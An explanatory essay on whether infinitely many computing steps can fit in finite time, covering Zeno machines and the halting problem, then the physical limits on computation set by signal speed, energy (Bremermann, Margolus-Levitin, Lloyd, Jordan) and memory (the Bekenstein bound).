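A quantity can have a limit even if it never stops changing. Thomson considered a machine that adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... at Russell's pace, and denied that it could arrive at 2, since every total it computes is less than 2. He was right about the individual steps, but if the machine moves a pointer along a scale, and the pointer's position obeys the limit rule, the pointer ends at 2 although no step put it there. The same is true if the machine writes its totals in binary on an unlimited tape, as 1, then 1.1, then 1.11 and so on. Each step adds a digit and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the result is 1.111..., which is another way of writing 2.

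### The Zeno machine and the halting problem

The mathematician Hermann Weyl applied this timing to a machine in 1927, in a passage quoted in *Supertasks and Spacetime* (O'Connell, 2018). Weyl argued that if Achilles really covers infinitely many separate stretches of a racecourse, there is no reason why a machine could not make infinitely many separate decisions, the first in half a minute, the second in a quarter of a minute, and so on. Such a machine could check every whole number and so settle any question about whether a number of some kind exists. Weyl added that the "receptive power of the brain" would have to keep up.

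Copeland's version, the accelerating Turing machine, performs each operation in half the time of the one before. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. Alan Turing listed its operations in 1936 without saying how long each takes. Copeland therefore holds that speeding them up leaves the program unchanged and that the accelerated device is still a Turing machine.

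Turing also proved that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. If some program could always determine this, one could write a second program that applies the first to its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. Running a program will show that it stops if it does, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one or never.

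A Zeno machine seems to supply the other half with a single flag. It takes one minute over its first operation and follows these instructions:

1. Write 0 on a reserved square of the tape.
2. Carry out the next step of the program being tested.
3. If the program has stopped, change the 0 to 1 and stop.
4. Otherwise return to instruction 2.

After two minutes, the flag is 1 if the program stops and 0 if it never does. The flag changes at most once, so it has a limit in either case. The same method would test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine would set the flag to 1 at the start and change it to 0 if it found a counterexample.

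If an ordinary computer follows these instructions, its flag settles on the same value as the Zeno machine's after finitely many steps. But a user who sees a 0 never knows whether it will change. The Zeno machine adds a time after which the flag can no longer change.

A single flag is not enough to answer more complicated questions, such as those in the NYU slides about whether some number stands in a given relation to every number. Suppose a machine is looking for a largest prime. It takes 2 as its candidate and replaces it each time it finds a larger prime. If there were a largest prime, the candidate would settle on it. Since there are infinitely many primes, the candidate grows forever and has no limit, and a flag that flipped at every replacement would raise the same problem as Thomson's lamp.

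| What the square holds | Successive values | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halting flag, program stops | 0, 0, ..., 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 |
| Halting flag, program never stops | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 |
| Latest digit of π | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, ... | none |
| Largest prime found so far | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, ... | none |

Acceleration does not eliminate undecidable questions either. Calude and Staiger cite Karl Svozil's proof that no accelerated machine can solve the halting problem for accelerated machines. They also observe in *A Note on Accelerated Turing Machines* that a machine using only a finite amount of tape has finitely many possible configurations. If it runs for long enough, it must return to one of them, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. An ordinary computer with enough memory could detect the repetition and report that the program never stops. Infinitely many steps therefore give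 a Zeno machine an advantage only if it also has unlimited memory.

### Does the machine compute the answer?

The mathematicians Petrus Potgieter and Elemér Rosinger called accelerating Turing machines "the work-horse of hypercomputation", meaning computation beyond what any ordinary Turing machine can do. But Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, so a Turing machine that solves it seems contradictory. Copeland responds by distinguishing two senses of computing. Turing's proof concerns the internal sense, in which a machine produces the answer by its own operations. The accelerating machine computes the answer only in an external sense, when someone reads the square after two minutes.

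Shagrir (2004), in *Super-tasks, accelerating Turing machines and uncomputability*, argues that the device that solves the halting problem is not a Turing machine. A Turing machine's rules determine each configuration from the one before, and no configuration comes immediately before the two-minute mark. The rules therefore allow the square to hold 0, 1, 17 or nothing at that point. People expect the right answer because they also think of the tape as a physical object whose marks stay in place. Shagrir accepts that a device with such a tape could solve the halting problem, but says that it would rely partly on the tape's physical behaviour, which is not part of the program.

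Müller thinks this "Benacerraf gap" is fatal. Bridging it to get an output requires adding the principle that the display changes only when the machine changes it, and he argues that this leads back to contradiction. Suppose a program writes each digit of π in turn into the same memory location, which holds some digit at the end. If that digit was the last one written, π has a last digit, which it does not. If it was not the last, the machine wrote another digit afterwards, so the location holds the wrong one.

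This contradiction arises because the digits of π never settle on one value. Müller concedes that a halting flag changes at most once and that neither possible answer contradicts anything. He looks for a principle that would allow the flag but forbid the π display. He tries three, including that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes and that anything that changes infinitely often must go out of existence. He finds that all three also rule out the halting machine, because even an unchanged 0 would have to be an effect of all the steps.

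The limit rule seems to do what he asks, since it gives the flag a final value and the π display none. Requiring the π display to keep changing and also to have a final value by this rule is inconsistent, but this does not make every other design inconsistent, as Shagrir says about Earman and Norton's treatment of the lamp. Müller's point about causes still matters in practice. A machine that broke down after ten steps would also leave a 0 on the square, so one can conclude "never stops" from the 0 only if one knows that the machine carried out infinitely many steps.

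Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Do accelerating Turing machines compute the uncomputable?* (2011), Copeland and Shagrir argue that the answer depends on what one means by an accelerating Turing machine, by computation and even by a Turing machine. They found that writers had been using "accelerating Turing machine" for two very different kinds of device, and they call these "end-stage-in" and "end-stage-out" machines. These definitions don't affect whether infinitely many steps can occur.

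### Beliefs and memories at the limit

A machine mind working at the doubling pace could be like either the flag or the lamp. Suppose it believes that a program never stops, and will change its view only if it sees the program stop. This belief has a limit, and if the mind survives and its beliefs obey the limit rule, it ends up with the right answer. Suppose instead that it considers a philosophical question and at every stage finds an argument that overturns its previous conclusion. Its opinion then has no limit, and thinking faster only shortens the time between reversals.

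Unlike yes-or-no opinions, degrees of confidence can approach a limit even if they never stop changing. A mind whose confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on keeps revising it, but the limit is 1. Averages can also settle when opinions do not. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the running average of an opinion that alternates forever approaches 1/2. A confidence of 1/2 is meaningful, unlike the half-lit lamp that Thomson rejected, but this average would record how often the mind had held each opinion, not how strong the evidence was.

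Memory raises a stranger problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle about a jar and an endless supply of numbered balls. At the first stage, someone puts in balls 1 to 10 and takes out ball 1. At the second, they put in balls 11 to 20 and take out ball 2, and so on at an accelerating pace. The jar gains nine balls at every stage. But every ball leaves at some stage, ball n at the nth, so if no ball jumps back in, the jar is empty at the end.

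The same reasoning applies to memories in place of balls. A mind that forms ten new memories at each stage and loses its oldest one has more and more memories up to T, but none at T. If it lost its newest memory at each stage instead, it would have as many memories at every stage as in the first case, but would end with infinitely many. The number of memories at each stage before T therefore does not determine how many are left at T.

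If a mind with fixed memory follows deterministic rules and receives no new input, it must eventually enter Calude and Staiger's cycle, repeating a configuration and then going through the same thoughts forever. Its complete state has a limit only if the cycle consists of a single configuration, in which case the mind has stopped thinking. Particular beliefs could still stay constant throughout a longer cycle. Chalmers's machines could avoid repetition if each generation had more memory than the last, but memory would then have to grow without bound before T.

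### What the speed explosion needs

Claims (a) and (b) concern only times before T, so the fact that the states of Thomson's lamp have no limit is not an objection to them. Chalmers's phrase "beyond any finite level" requires only (a). If a theorem or design takes the machines finitely many steps, they finish it before T, whatever happens to them afterwards.

People would have very little time to read most of these results before T, though. After 29 generations, or 58 subjective years, less than a quarter of a second of the four years remains. Later discoveries would be useful to humans only if a record of them survived past T, which is a much weaker requirement than (c). If the machines write down a proof and never change it, the record is constant from then on, so it has a limit even if the minds that wrote it do not. Claim (c) is needed for results that depend on the whole infinite run,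 such as learning from the flag that a program never stops, and for talking to a mind that has already done an infinite amount of thinking.

Logic allows infinitely many steps in a finite time, and it allows a mind whose beliefs have settled by T. The mind's state at T could even be unrelated to anything that came before, as Aladdin's lamp could be on. But logic does rule out a final step in a series that has none, and a display that flips until T and then shows the limit of its flips. Benacerraf suggested that logic alone could rule out every supertask if the meaning of "task" included a minimum duration. It does not seem to, but physics might impose a minimum duration on the tasks of a particular machine.

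### The lamp with a metre of wire

Benacerraf and the philosopher Hilary Putnam later wrote that infinitely many operations in a finite time are conceivable but not physically possible, mainly because nothing can exceed the speed of light. O'Connell illustrates this with a lamp that has a metre of wire between switch and bulb. He assumes the switch works instantly and requires only that each signal reach the bulb before the next one is due. If the first interval is half a second and each later one is half as long, the 29th signal would have to travel at more than 500 million metres per second, while light travels at about 300 million.

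A slower start helps little. Suppose the first press takes 30 seconds, so the whole series should take a minute. After 33 halvings, a press lasts 3.49 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light needs 3.34 nanoseconds to travel a metre, so the signal can still just arrive in time. The next halving cuts the press to 1.75 nanoseconds, and the signal arrives too late. The schedule therefore fails after 34 presses, with about 3.5 nanoseconds of the minute left.

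O'Connell's requirement is stricter than a lamp needs. A wire can carry several pulses at once, so the bulb could run a few nanoseconds behind the switch. But the requirement applies to serial thought, where each step cannot start until the previous one finishes, and this is why signal delay limits real computers. It also applies to the button, which has to move some distance at every press. If that distance is a millimetre, even a button travelling at the speed of light is too slow at the 44th halving.

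Shortening the wire postpones the failure but does not prevent it, since making the wire a thousand times shorter allows only about ten more halvings. A wire as short as an atom is wide would fail at the 67th, and one about the size of a proton at the 83rd. The only way to keep going is for the distances to shrink along with the times. (Proposals based on general relativity avoid the problem differently, by giving the machine and its user different clocks.)

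The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such a shrinking arrangement, devised by the philosopher Jon Pérez Laraudogoitia. Infinitely many particles of equal mass stand in a row, with gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on between them. Another particle hits the first and stops, the first hits the second and stops, and so on down the row. The motion passes along at a constant speed, so infinitely many collisions take place within one second without anything going faster than the original particle. To fit, however, the particles must get smaller along the row while keeping the same mass, so their density increases without limit.

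## The limit that energy sets on computing speed

Even if the parts of a machine could shrink forever, its energy would be finite, and many physicists hold that finite energy means finite speed. Quantum mechanics links energy to frequency through Planck's constant h, about 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds, so dividing an energy by h gives a number of events per second. In Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), the physicist Lev Levitin called this limit "an absolute law of nature, just like the speed of light".

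Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli calculated that, for the same energy, a perfect quantum computer would perform about ten quadrillion times as many operations per second as the fastest processors of the day. Levitin expected Moore's law to close the gap in 75 to 80 years. An increase of that size takes about 53 doublings, or about 80 years at 18 months each. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought Moore's law would probably last no more than 20 years. But he welcomed the limit, because he thought a theory of physics that allowed infinitely fast computation might be flawed.

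### Bremermann's conjecture

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of this kind decades earlier. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed whenever it passed through a channel inside the machine, such as the connection between the memory and the arithmetic unit. The mass included the power supply. His argument went as follows:

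1. A machine has to represent information physically, for example by which energy levels it occupies. By E = mc², a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy for this purpose.
2. By the energy-time uncertainty principle, a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot determine an energy more finely than h/Δt.
3. The machine's energy therefore divides into at most mc²Δt/h distinguishable portions. The best use of them is to store one bit in each, as present or absent. (A single ladder of n levels would store only about log₂ n bits.)
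4. The machine can therefore read at most mc²Δt/h bits in a time Δt, which is a rate of mc²/h.

The rate mc²/h, now known as Bremermann's limit, is about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. Bremermann's own figure is higher because he rounded up.

Bremermann wanted to show that raw speed would not solve the hard problems of his day. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10^93 bits, while chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. Bremermann told W. W. Bledsoe about the conjecture, and Bledsoe combined it with the speed of light and the density of matter on Earth to argue for a limit on serial speed. He concluded that no computer could fetch information from its memory in less than 10^−20 seconds.

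Bremermann admitted that his argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem", and critics attacked the second step in particular. Deffner and Campbell (2017) recount in *Quantum speed limits* that the uncertainty relation for position and momentum follows from the mathematics of quantum theory, but the one for energy and time needed a separate justification. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm supplied it in 1945. They showed that a system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to change into a fully distinguishable state. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm later pointed out that this limits how fast the system changes by itself, but not how quickly someone can measure an energy. Lloyd reports two further criticisms of Bremermann, including that he had ignored the possibility that several states share the same energy.

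Bremermann's *Quantum noise and information* (1967) argued that a single quantum, the smallest unit of a signal, cannot have more energy than the whole machine. The signal's frequency therefore cannot exceed E/h, where E is the machine's total energy and h is Planck's constant. Bremermann put this maximum frequency into Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel and treated the uncertainty in energy as the noise. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bekenstein and Schiffer, 1990) gives his eventual result as E/h × log₂(1 + 4π), or about 3.76E/h bits per second. Critics objected that Shannon's formula is classical and that the link between noise and uncertainty was obscure.

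Bekenstein and Schiffer derived Bremermann's original figure another way. They approximate the energy of each quantum in a signal of duration τ as a whole multiple of h/τ. If the total energy is at most E, the quanta can combine in at most 2^(Eτ/h) ways, so the signal carries at most Eτ/h bits. Dividing by τ gives a maximum rate of E/h.

But this is a limit on communication through a single channel. Bekenstein and Schiffer left limits on computation out of their review because they thought nobody yet understood well enough how an elementary step of computing relates to sending and storing information. Their limit also applies only if every signal's energy is capped. If only the average energy is fixed, a receiver who knows when to expect a signal can exceed the limit, because silence can then serve as a message that uses no energy.

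### The shortest time to a distinguishable state

A more secure limit comes from counting states instead of bits. Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as with a 0 and a 1 in an ordinary memory chip. If two states overlap, no measurement can always tell them apart.

Mandelstam and Tamm's formula gives the minimum time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state, based on the spread of its energy. A system with a tiny chance of having an enormous energy can have a small average energy and a huge spread, so the formula would allow it to change almost instantly. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that the average energy sets a separate limit.

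The proof is short. A quantum state is a superposition, or weighted combination, of states with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, measured from the lowest energy the system can have. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the energy Eₙ. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, making Eₙ/h turns per second. The overlap S between the starting state and the state at time t is the weighted average of these turning hands:

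S(t) = Σ pₙ [cos(2πEₙt/h) − i sin(2πEₙt/h)]

The two states are orthogonal when S is zero, which requires the average cosine and the average sine both to be zero. Margolus and Levitin then used an inequality that holds for every x from 0 upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Setting x to 2πEₙt/h and averaging over all the energies eliminates the sine and cosine terms at the moment of orthogonality. With E as the average energy, this leaves

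0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h

so t is at least h/4E. The two sides of the inequality are equal only at x = 0 and x = π, so the fastest possible system has just two energies, 0 and 2E, with equal probability. After a time h/4E the second hand has made half a turn and the state is orthogonal to the original. After the same time again, the system is back where it started. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), Levitin and Toffoli proved that only a state of this kind reaches both their own limit and that of Mandelstam and Tamm.

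A computer has to do more than alternate between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system going round a cycle of N orthogonal states at a steady pace needs at least

(N − 1)/N × h/2E

for each move. This is h/4E for two states and h/3E for three, and it approaches h/2E as the cycle gets longer. The reason is that a system which returns to its starting state after a time τ can contain only energies that are whole multiples of h/τ. To visit N orthogonal states in that time it needs N such energies in equal proportions. Even the lowest N of them average (N − 1)/2 multiples, and this fixes the minimum energy for a given speed.

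An ordinary large object can also move through a long, non-repeating sequence of states at a rate of nearly 2E/h. In *The maximum average rate of state change*, Margolus (2011) extended the result, showing that average energy determines the minimum time needed to pass through any number of distinct states. Each additional joule allows at most about 3 × 10^33 more distinct states per second.

E is the energy that the computer contains, and the computer does not have to use it up. How much heat a calculation must release is a separate question. Margolus and Levitin note that E includes only the energy above the minimum that the system can reach. If a computer's atoms must stay intact, E therefore excludes the energy in their mass. They also count only the states that a system passes through in its own rest frame, because even an unchanging atom passes through a series of distinct positions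 relative to a moving observer. Moving past a computer therefore does not increase its computing speed.

### One kilogram of computer

Lloyd applied the shorter time, h/4E, to logic gates. To perform a NOT, one can expose a quantum bit to a field that gives it two equally likely energies. The bit then flips in exactly the minimum time. Other gates can work similarly. Together, all the gates can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, which Lloyd writes as 2E/πħ, where ħ is h/2π.

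Seth Lloyd assumed that a one-kilogram computer could use all of its mass as energy. That energy, 8.99 × 10^16 joules, is enough for 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's limit. Operations that pass through many states run at half that speed.

| What the limit counts | Formula | Rate for one kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits passing through channels (Bremermann) | mc²/h | 1.36 × 10^50 per second |
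| Distinguishable states in a long sequence (Margolus and Levitin) | 2mc²/h | 2.71 × 10^50 per second |
| Two-state operations, added over all gates (Lloyd) | 4mc²/h | 5.43 × 10^50 per second |

Lloyd explains that real laptops are much slower because nearly all of their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit. A computer with one joule available for logic could perform at most about 6 × 10^33 operations per second.

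Lloyd's total is a poor guide to how fast a single chain of thought could run. If one gate had all the energy, each operation would take 1.8 × 10^−51 seconds. Light travels only 5.5 × 10^−43 metres in that time, far less than the width of a proton, so signal delay would limit a serial machine's speed long before energy did.

The limit matters for infinite thought because it is finite. The theorem applies to an isolated system, so the system must include the machine's fuel, as in Bremermann's calculation. If E includes all the energy that Chalmers's machines will use in their four years, one kilogram could pass through about 3.4 × 10^58 distinguishable states before T. More fuel raises the number in proportion, but no finite amount makes it infinite. If every step of thought needs a new distinguishable state, the energy limit alone rules out claims (a), (b) and (c) for a digital machine.

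### Laboratory tests

Physicists have tested both speed limits at very low energies. In an experiment published in 2021, Gal Ness and colleagues followed the motion of a single atom in a trap made of laser light and measured how quickly its state moved away from the initial one. The rate never exceeded either limit. In one regime the spread of the energy set the tighter limit throughout, while in the other the average energy set it at longer times.

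A quantum computer can come close to the limit, according to *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025). People who use IBM's quantum processors over the internet cannot inspect the hardware, but they can use a speed limit to estimate a gate's energy from its duration. For gates acting on one, two and three quantum bits, the estimates were of the same order as the energies that engineers typically use to drive such circuits. This suggests that the gates run near the limit, though measuring that processor's energy directly would be stronger evidence.

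A system's surroundings can also change how fast it evolves. Deffner and Campbell describe work showing that a system can evolve faster if its environment retains information about their past interaction. An experiment with light in a cavity confirmed this. Such systems are not isolated, so they do not violate Margolus and Levitin's theorem, and physicists have derived separate speed limits for them.

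Noise makes the limit harder to reach. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* gives examples of pure states that reach it exactly, but *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with some probability of being in each of its possible states can never reach it.

These results support the limits on how quickly a state can change, as expected, since those limits follow from the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But none of the experiments shows that a computer has to reach a new distinguishable state at every step.

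### Many steps, few distinguishable states

It seems natural that energy should limit computing speed, since a classical gate that changes a bit leaves the machine in a different state. There is also an argument from the uncertainty principle. A system with a small spread of energy cannot time its gates precisely, so if the gates came too closely together, their order would seem to become uncertain and the computation would fail.

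Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that both of these reasons fail. He described a family of quantum computers whose clock speed, meaning the number of gates they apply per second, grows without limit relative to their energy. (He gives Margolus and Levitin's minimum time as h/2E instead of h/4E. The larger figure is correct for long sequences but too large for a single flip, and the difference does not affect his argument.)

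His computers are based on a design by the physicists Richard Feynman and Alexei Kitaev. Suppose a program consists of G gates. One set of quantum bits, or qubits, holds the data. Another set serves as a clock, a row of qubits in which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. The position of the 1 shows how many gates the computer has applied. Interactions that each involve at most four qubits move the 1 to the next position and apply the corresponding gate to the data in a single process, without any outside trigger. They can also move the 1 back and undo the gate.

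The stages of the program therefore form a line, from the untouched data with the clock at 0 to the finished result with the clock at G. Feynman and Kitaev's computer behaves like a particle moving along this line. In quantum mechanics, a particle can have low energy only if it is spread out smoothly rather than confined to a small space. So Jordan starts the clock in a broad wavepacket, a superposition of many neighbouring clock positions that travels along the line. Its width is comparable to G, the length of the program.

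A packet this wide would normally start with some of the gates already applied, which would make the computation look faster than it is. Jordan avoids this by adding about G idle steps before the program and about G after it. The packet begins entirely within the first idle stretch, where the data are unchanged at every clock position. It ends in the last stretch, where the data hold the finished result at every position.

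The packet reaches an orthogonal state only when it no longer overlaps with its earlier position. A packet G positions wide has to move about G positions to do so. On a line of 3G positions, it therefore passes through essentially three distinguishable states, at the start, middle and end, however many gates the program has. A single gate moves the packet by a tiny fraction of its width and leaves the state of the whole computer almost unchanged.

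The computer still applies the gates in the right order. The time of each gate is extremely uncertain, as the uncertainty principle requires, but the uncertainties are all correlated. In every part of the superposition where the clock is at 7, the computer has applied gates 1 to 7 in sequence and no others. Similarly, if a train leaves at an unknown hour, its arrival time at each station is unknown, but the order of the stations is certain.

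In the basic version, the interaction strength stays the same as the program gets longer. The running time then grows as G² while the energy shrinks as 1/G². The computer applies gates more slowly as G increases, but its energy falls faster, so the ratio of clock speed to energy grows in proportion to G.

Jordan gives an example with 2G idle steps at each end. The packet spreads a little as it travels, and when the run finishes, the data hold the finished result with a probability of at least 88%. By his formulas, the energy multiplied by the running time is about 11.5h for any large G. At a rate of 2E/h, that allows about 23 distinguishable states. A computer that moved to a new distinguishable state at each of a million gates would need a product of about 500,000h.

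He also describes a version in which the packet keeps its shape. In this version, the clock speed stays constant as programs get longer, while the spread of energy falls as 1/G. But the average energy is not close to the minimum, so this version undermines only the limit based on spread. The case against a limit based on average energy depends on the basic version.

### Interaction strength and noise

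None of these computers gets faster in absolute terms as G grows. For the clock speed to increase without limit at a fixed energy, the interactions would have to become stronger by a factor of about G² in the basic version and G in the other. Jordan leaves open whether any design could reach unlimited clock speed with both energy and interaction strength bounded. If none can, a limit on interaction strength would restore a limit on speed.

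Jordan also leaves open whether such a computer could work despite noise. A real machine would have imperfect parts and could not be fully isolated from its surroundings, and nobody knew whether error correction could protect a computation running at such low energies. Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, but he concludes that energy alone does not rule it out. Proving a speed limit, he concludes, requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel.

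None of his computers is a Zeno machine either, because each is built for a program of a particular length, and a longer program needs a longer clock. Together they are only what Thomson called an "infinity of possible machines".

Research on clocks supports Jordan's point that orthogonal states are a poor measure of progress. *Quantum clocks are more precise than classical ones* (2018) compares two designs. The first passes through orthogonal states in quick succession. The second takes far longer to reach a single orthogonal state than the first takes to complete its entire cycle. Yet the second should keep better time, according to the paper's calculations, because the first clock's state becomes very spread out between one orthogonal state and the next.

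*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still uses energy to count operations. It defines the physical difficulty of a problem as the smallest value of 2Et/πħ among the physical processes that solve it, where E is energy and t is time. The paper argues that this minimum is proportional to the number of logical steps, because quantum computers already work at the limit. But in Jordan's basic design, Et does not depend on the number of gates in the program. If his computers count as possible physical processes, the minimum cannot keep growing with the number of steps.

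The two can be reconciled if E is defined more narrowly. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* specifies that quantum computers reach the limit when E is the energy of the interactions that apply the gates, and Lloyd likewise uses the energy of interaction between a bit and the field. With this definition, 4E/h is a good estimate of how fast a conventional gate can work. But it then relies on the assumption Jordan says might be needed, that interaction strength is limited, and it no longer follows from the machine's total energy.

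*Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) proves that a universal computer, one able to run any program, can reach the speed the limit allows. The paper notes that the limit alone does not guarantee this, because a computer has to do much more than pass through orthogonal states in time with its gates. The proof makes the limit a realistic target for computers that use a new orthogonal state for each gate, though Jordan's computers use far fewer states.

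*A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026), which cites Jordan, considers measurable quantities instead of states. It uses the average energy to limit how much the expected values of these quantities can change in a given time.

If people outside a thinking machine could look at it after each step and reliably find a new result, those results would be distinguishable states, and the theorem would limit how quickly they could appear. Jordan's computer does not allow this kind of step-by-step observation. Measuring its clock partway through would fix the 1 at a single position and destroy the broad packet. By his equations, the average energy would then jump from roughly 1/G² to 2, in units of the interaction strength. A mind running on such a computer could reach its conclusion with very little energy, but it could not report its thoughts one by one along the way.

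## The limits set by memory, signal speed and free energy

A machine that thinks forever needs energy, memory for new thoughts and a way to remove errors. Its speed depends on how quickly signals can travel between its parts. The most general limit on memory comes from a thought experiment about black holes.

### Lowering a box into a black hole

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. If that number is W, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A system with W states can store log₂ W bits, which equals S/(k ln 2), so a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory.

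By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. Black holes seem to break this law. If someone throws a box of hot gas into one, the gas's entropy disappears as far as anyone outside can tell. In 1972 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, then a graduate student, proposed that a black hole has entropy of its own, in proportion to the area of its horizon, the surface beyond which nothing can return. The law then survives only if the hole gains at least as much entropy as the box had. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, works through the hardest case, using a spherical box with radius R, energy E and entropy S:

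1. A black hole of mass M has entropy 4πkGM²/ħc, where G is the gravitational constant. Adding a small mass m raises this by 8πkGMm/ħc.
2. Anyone trying to break the law wants the box to add as little mass as possible. They therefore lower it slowly on a string and let its weight do useful work on the way down, like the weight in a grandfather clock. The hole receives only the energy that is left.
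3. At the horizon itself, nothing would be left. But the box has a size, and its centre can get no closer than R before part of it falls in. If they let go there, it adds a mass of ER/4GM.
4. The hole's entropy then rises by 8πkGM/ħc × ER/4GM, which is 2πkRE/ħc. This has to be at least S.

The mass of the black hole cancels out, and so does G. The result is a limit on the box alone, the Bekenstein bound:

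S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

Critics objected to the slow lowering, because the radiation that surrounds a black hole might hold the box up. Bekenstein's *Black holes and information theory* gives a simpler version of the argument without the string. The box falls from so far away that the hole radiates exactly the energy E during the fall. The hole ends with the mass and entropy it started with, so the radiation must carry at least as much entropy as the box had. This gives the same formula, but with 2π replaced by a number that is larger by a factor of less than a hundred.

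### One kilogram of memory

For one kilogram within a radius of 10 cm, counting all of its mass as energy, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd calculated a much lower figure for his one-litre computer, 2.13 × 10^31 bits, from the entropy of a kilogram's worth of energy in the form of pure radiation. The temperature would be nearly 600 million degrees. Adding more kinds of low-mass particle would raise the memory only slightly, since 10,000 times as many kinds would give ten times the memory.

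The two figures differ because the bound grows in proportion to RE, while the entropy of radiation grows only as (RE)^(3/4). Bekenstein cites a result by Gilad Gour that the 3/4 power applies to any system whose entropy is proportional to its size, as in ordinary materials. For a kilogram within 10 cm, (RE/ħc)^(3/4) is about 10^31, in line with Lloyd's estimate.

A separate limit on the information an object can hold depends on the surface area of a sphere enclosing it. The physicist Leonard Susskind imagined a shell of matter collapsing onto an object inside a sphere until the sphere becomes a black hole. *Jerusalem Lectures on Black Holes and Quantum Information* (2014) explains that the object's entropy cannot exceed that of the final black hole. This allows about 10^69 bits per square metre of surface, which is usually a very loose limit. For a compact disc, Bekenstein compared the 10^68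 bits allowed by the area limit with the 10^40 allowed by his own bound. The technology of the time stored 10^10 bits.

The area limit divided by the Bekenstein bound equals R divided by the radius of a black hole with the same mass. The two limits are therefore equal for a black hole, and their ratio grows as the same mass is spread over a larger radius.

| One kilogram | Memory in bits |
| --- | --- |
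| Area limit for a sphere of radius 10 cm | 1.7 × 10^68 |
| Bekenstein bound for the same sphere | 2.6 × 10^42 |
| Radiation filling one litre | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per atomic nucleus | about 10^25 |

### How far the bound is proved

Physicists argued about the Bekenstein bound for decades, partly because its terms are hard to define. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and fluctuations on either side of any boundary are correlated. A strict calculation therefore gives a region infinite entropy and infinite energy, as *Energy Conditions and Quantum Information* (2025) notes.

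The inequality also had apparent counterexamples. The fields in some cavities have negative energy and zero entropy, which breaks the inequality unless E includes the mass of the walls, as Bekenstein insisted it should. Another objection was hypothetical. If nature had a huge number n of different kinds of photon, a single photon of unknown kind would have an entropy of k ln n with no more energy than any other photon, so a large enough n would break the inequality.

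Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, solved the problem of definition by subtracting what empty space contributes. Let ΔS be the entropy in a region minus the entropy the same region has when empty. Let ΔK be the extra energy in the region, with each part of it multiplied by its distance from the boundary and by 2π/ħc. (This recipe is for a region that fills half of space; other shapes need other weights.) With entropy in units of k, ΔK − ΔS equals a quantity called relative entropy, which measures how well someone confined to the region could tell its state from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, so

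ΔS ≤ ΔK

For a compact object at a distance R from the boundary, ΔK is about 2πRE/ħc, which gives Bekenstein's formula. Having many kinds of photon no longer violates the bound, because they also increase the entropy of empty space, and the difference between the two entropies levels off. Casini concluded that the bound adds no new constraint once quantum effects are included. The bound follows from quantum field theory, so it does not depend on guesses about black holes.

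Later work has proved related inequalities. Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, showed that relative entropy is at most 2πR times the energy, in units where ħ and c are 1. Hollands and Longo (2025), in *Bekenstein Bound for Approximately Local Charged States*, extended the bound to states that are only approximately confined to the region. But Longo wrote that a complete derivation of Bekenstein's original inequality was "not available yet", and *Bounding relative entropy for non-unitary excitations in quantum field theory* (2026) still calls the original inequality a conjecture.

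Even a proved limit on entropy may not limit every kind of information. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) considered a sender, Alice, who is at rest, and a receiver, Bob, who is accelerating. Bob has access to only part of space and detects faint thermal radiation that adds noise to Alice's signals. They found that the Bekenstein bound limits how many ordinary bits and qubits Bob can receive, but not how many "zero-bits", a weaker resource. Zero-bits let Bob check whether Alice's quantum state matches any particular state he chooses, but not recover it. The number of zero-bits he can receive grows without limit as the number of particle species increases.

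When Hayden and Wang also restricted where Alice could act and how much energy she could use, the bound limited zero-bits as well. A computer that writes and reads its own memory in one place seems closer to this case, though Hayden and Wang did not study computers. In any case, a digital mind's memory consists of ordinary bits.

### Why endless thought needs endless memory

Calude and Staiger showed that a deterministic machine with finite memory and no new input must eventually repeat itself. With n bits of memory, it has 2^n possible configurations, so it enters a loop within 2^n steps.

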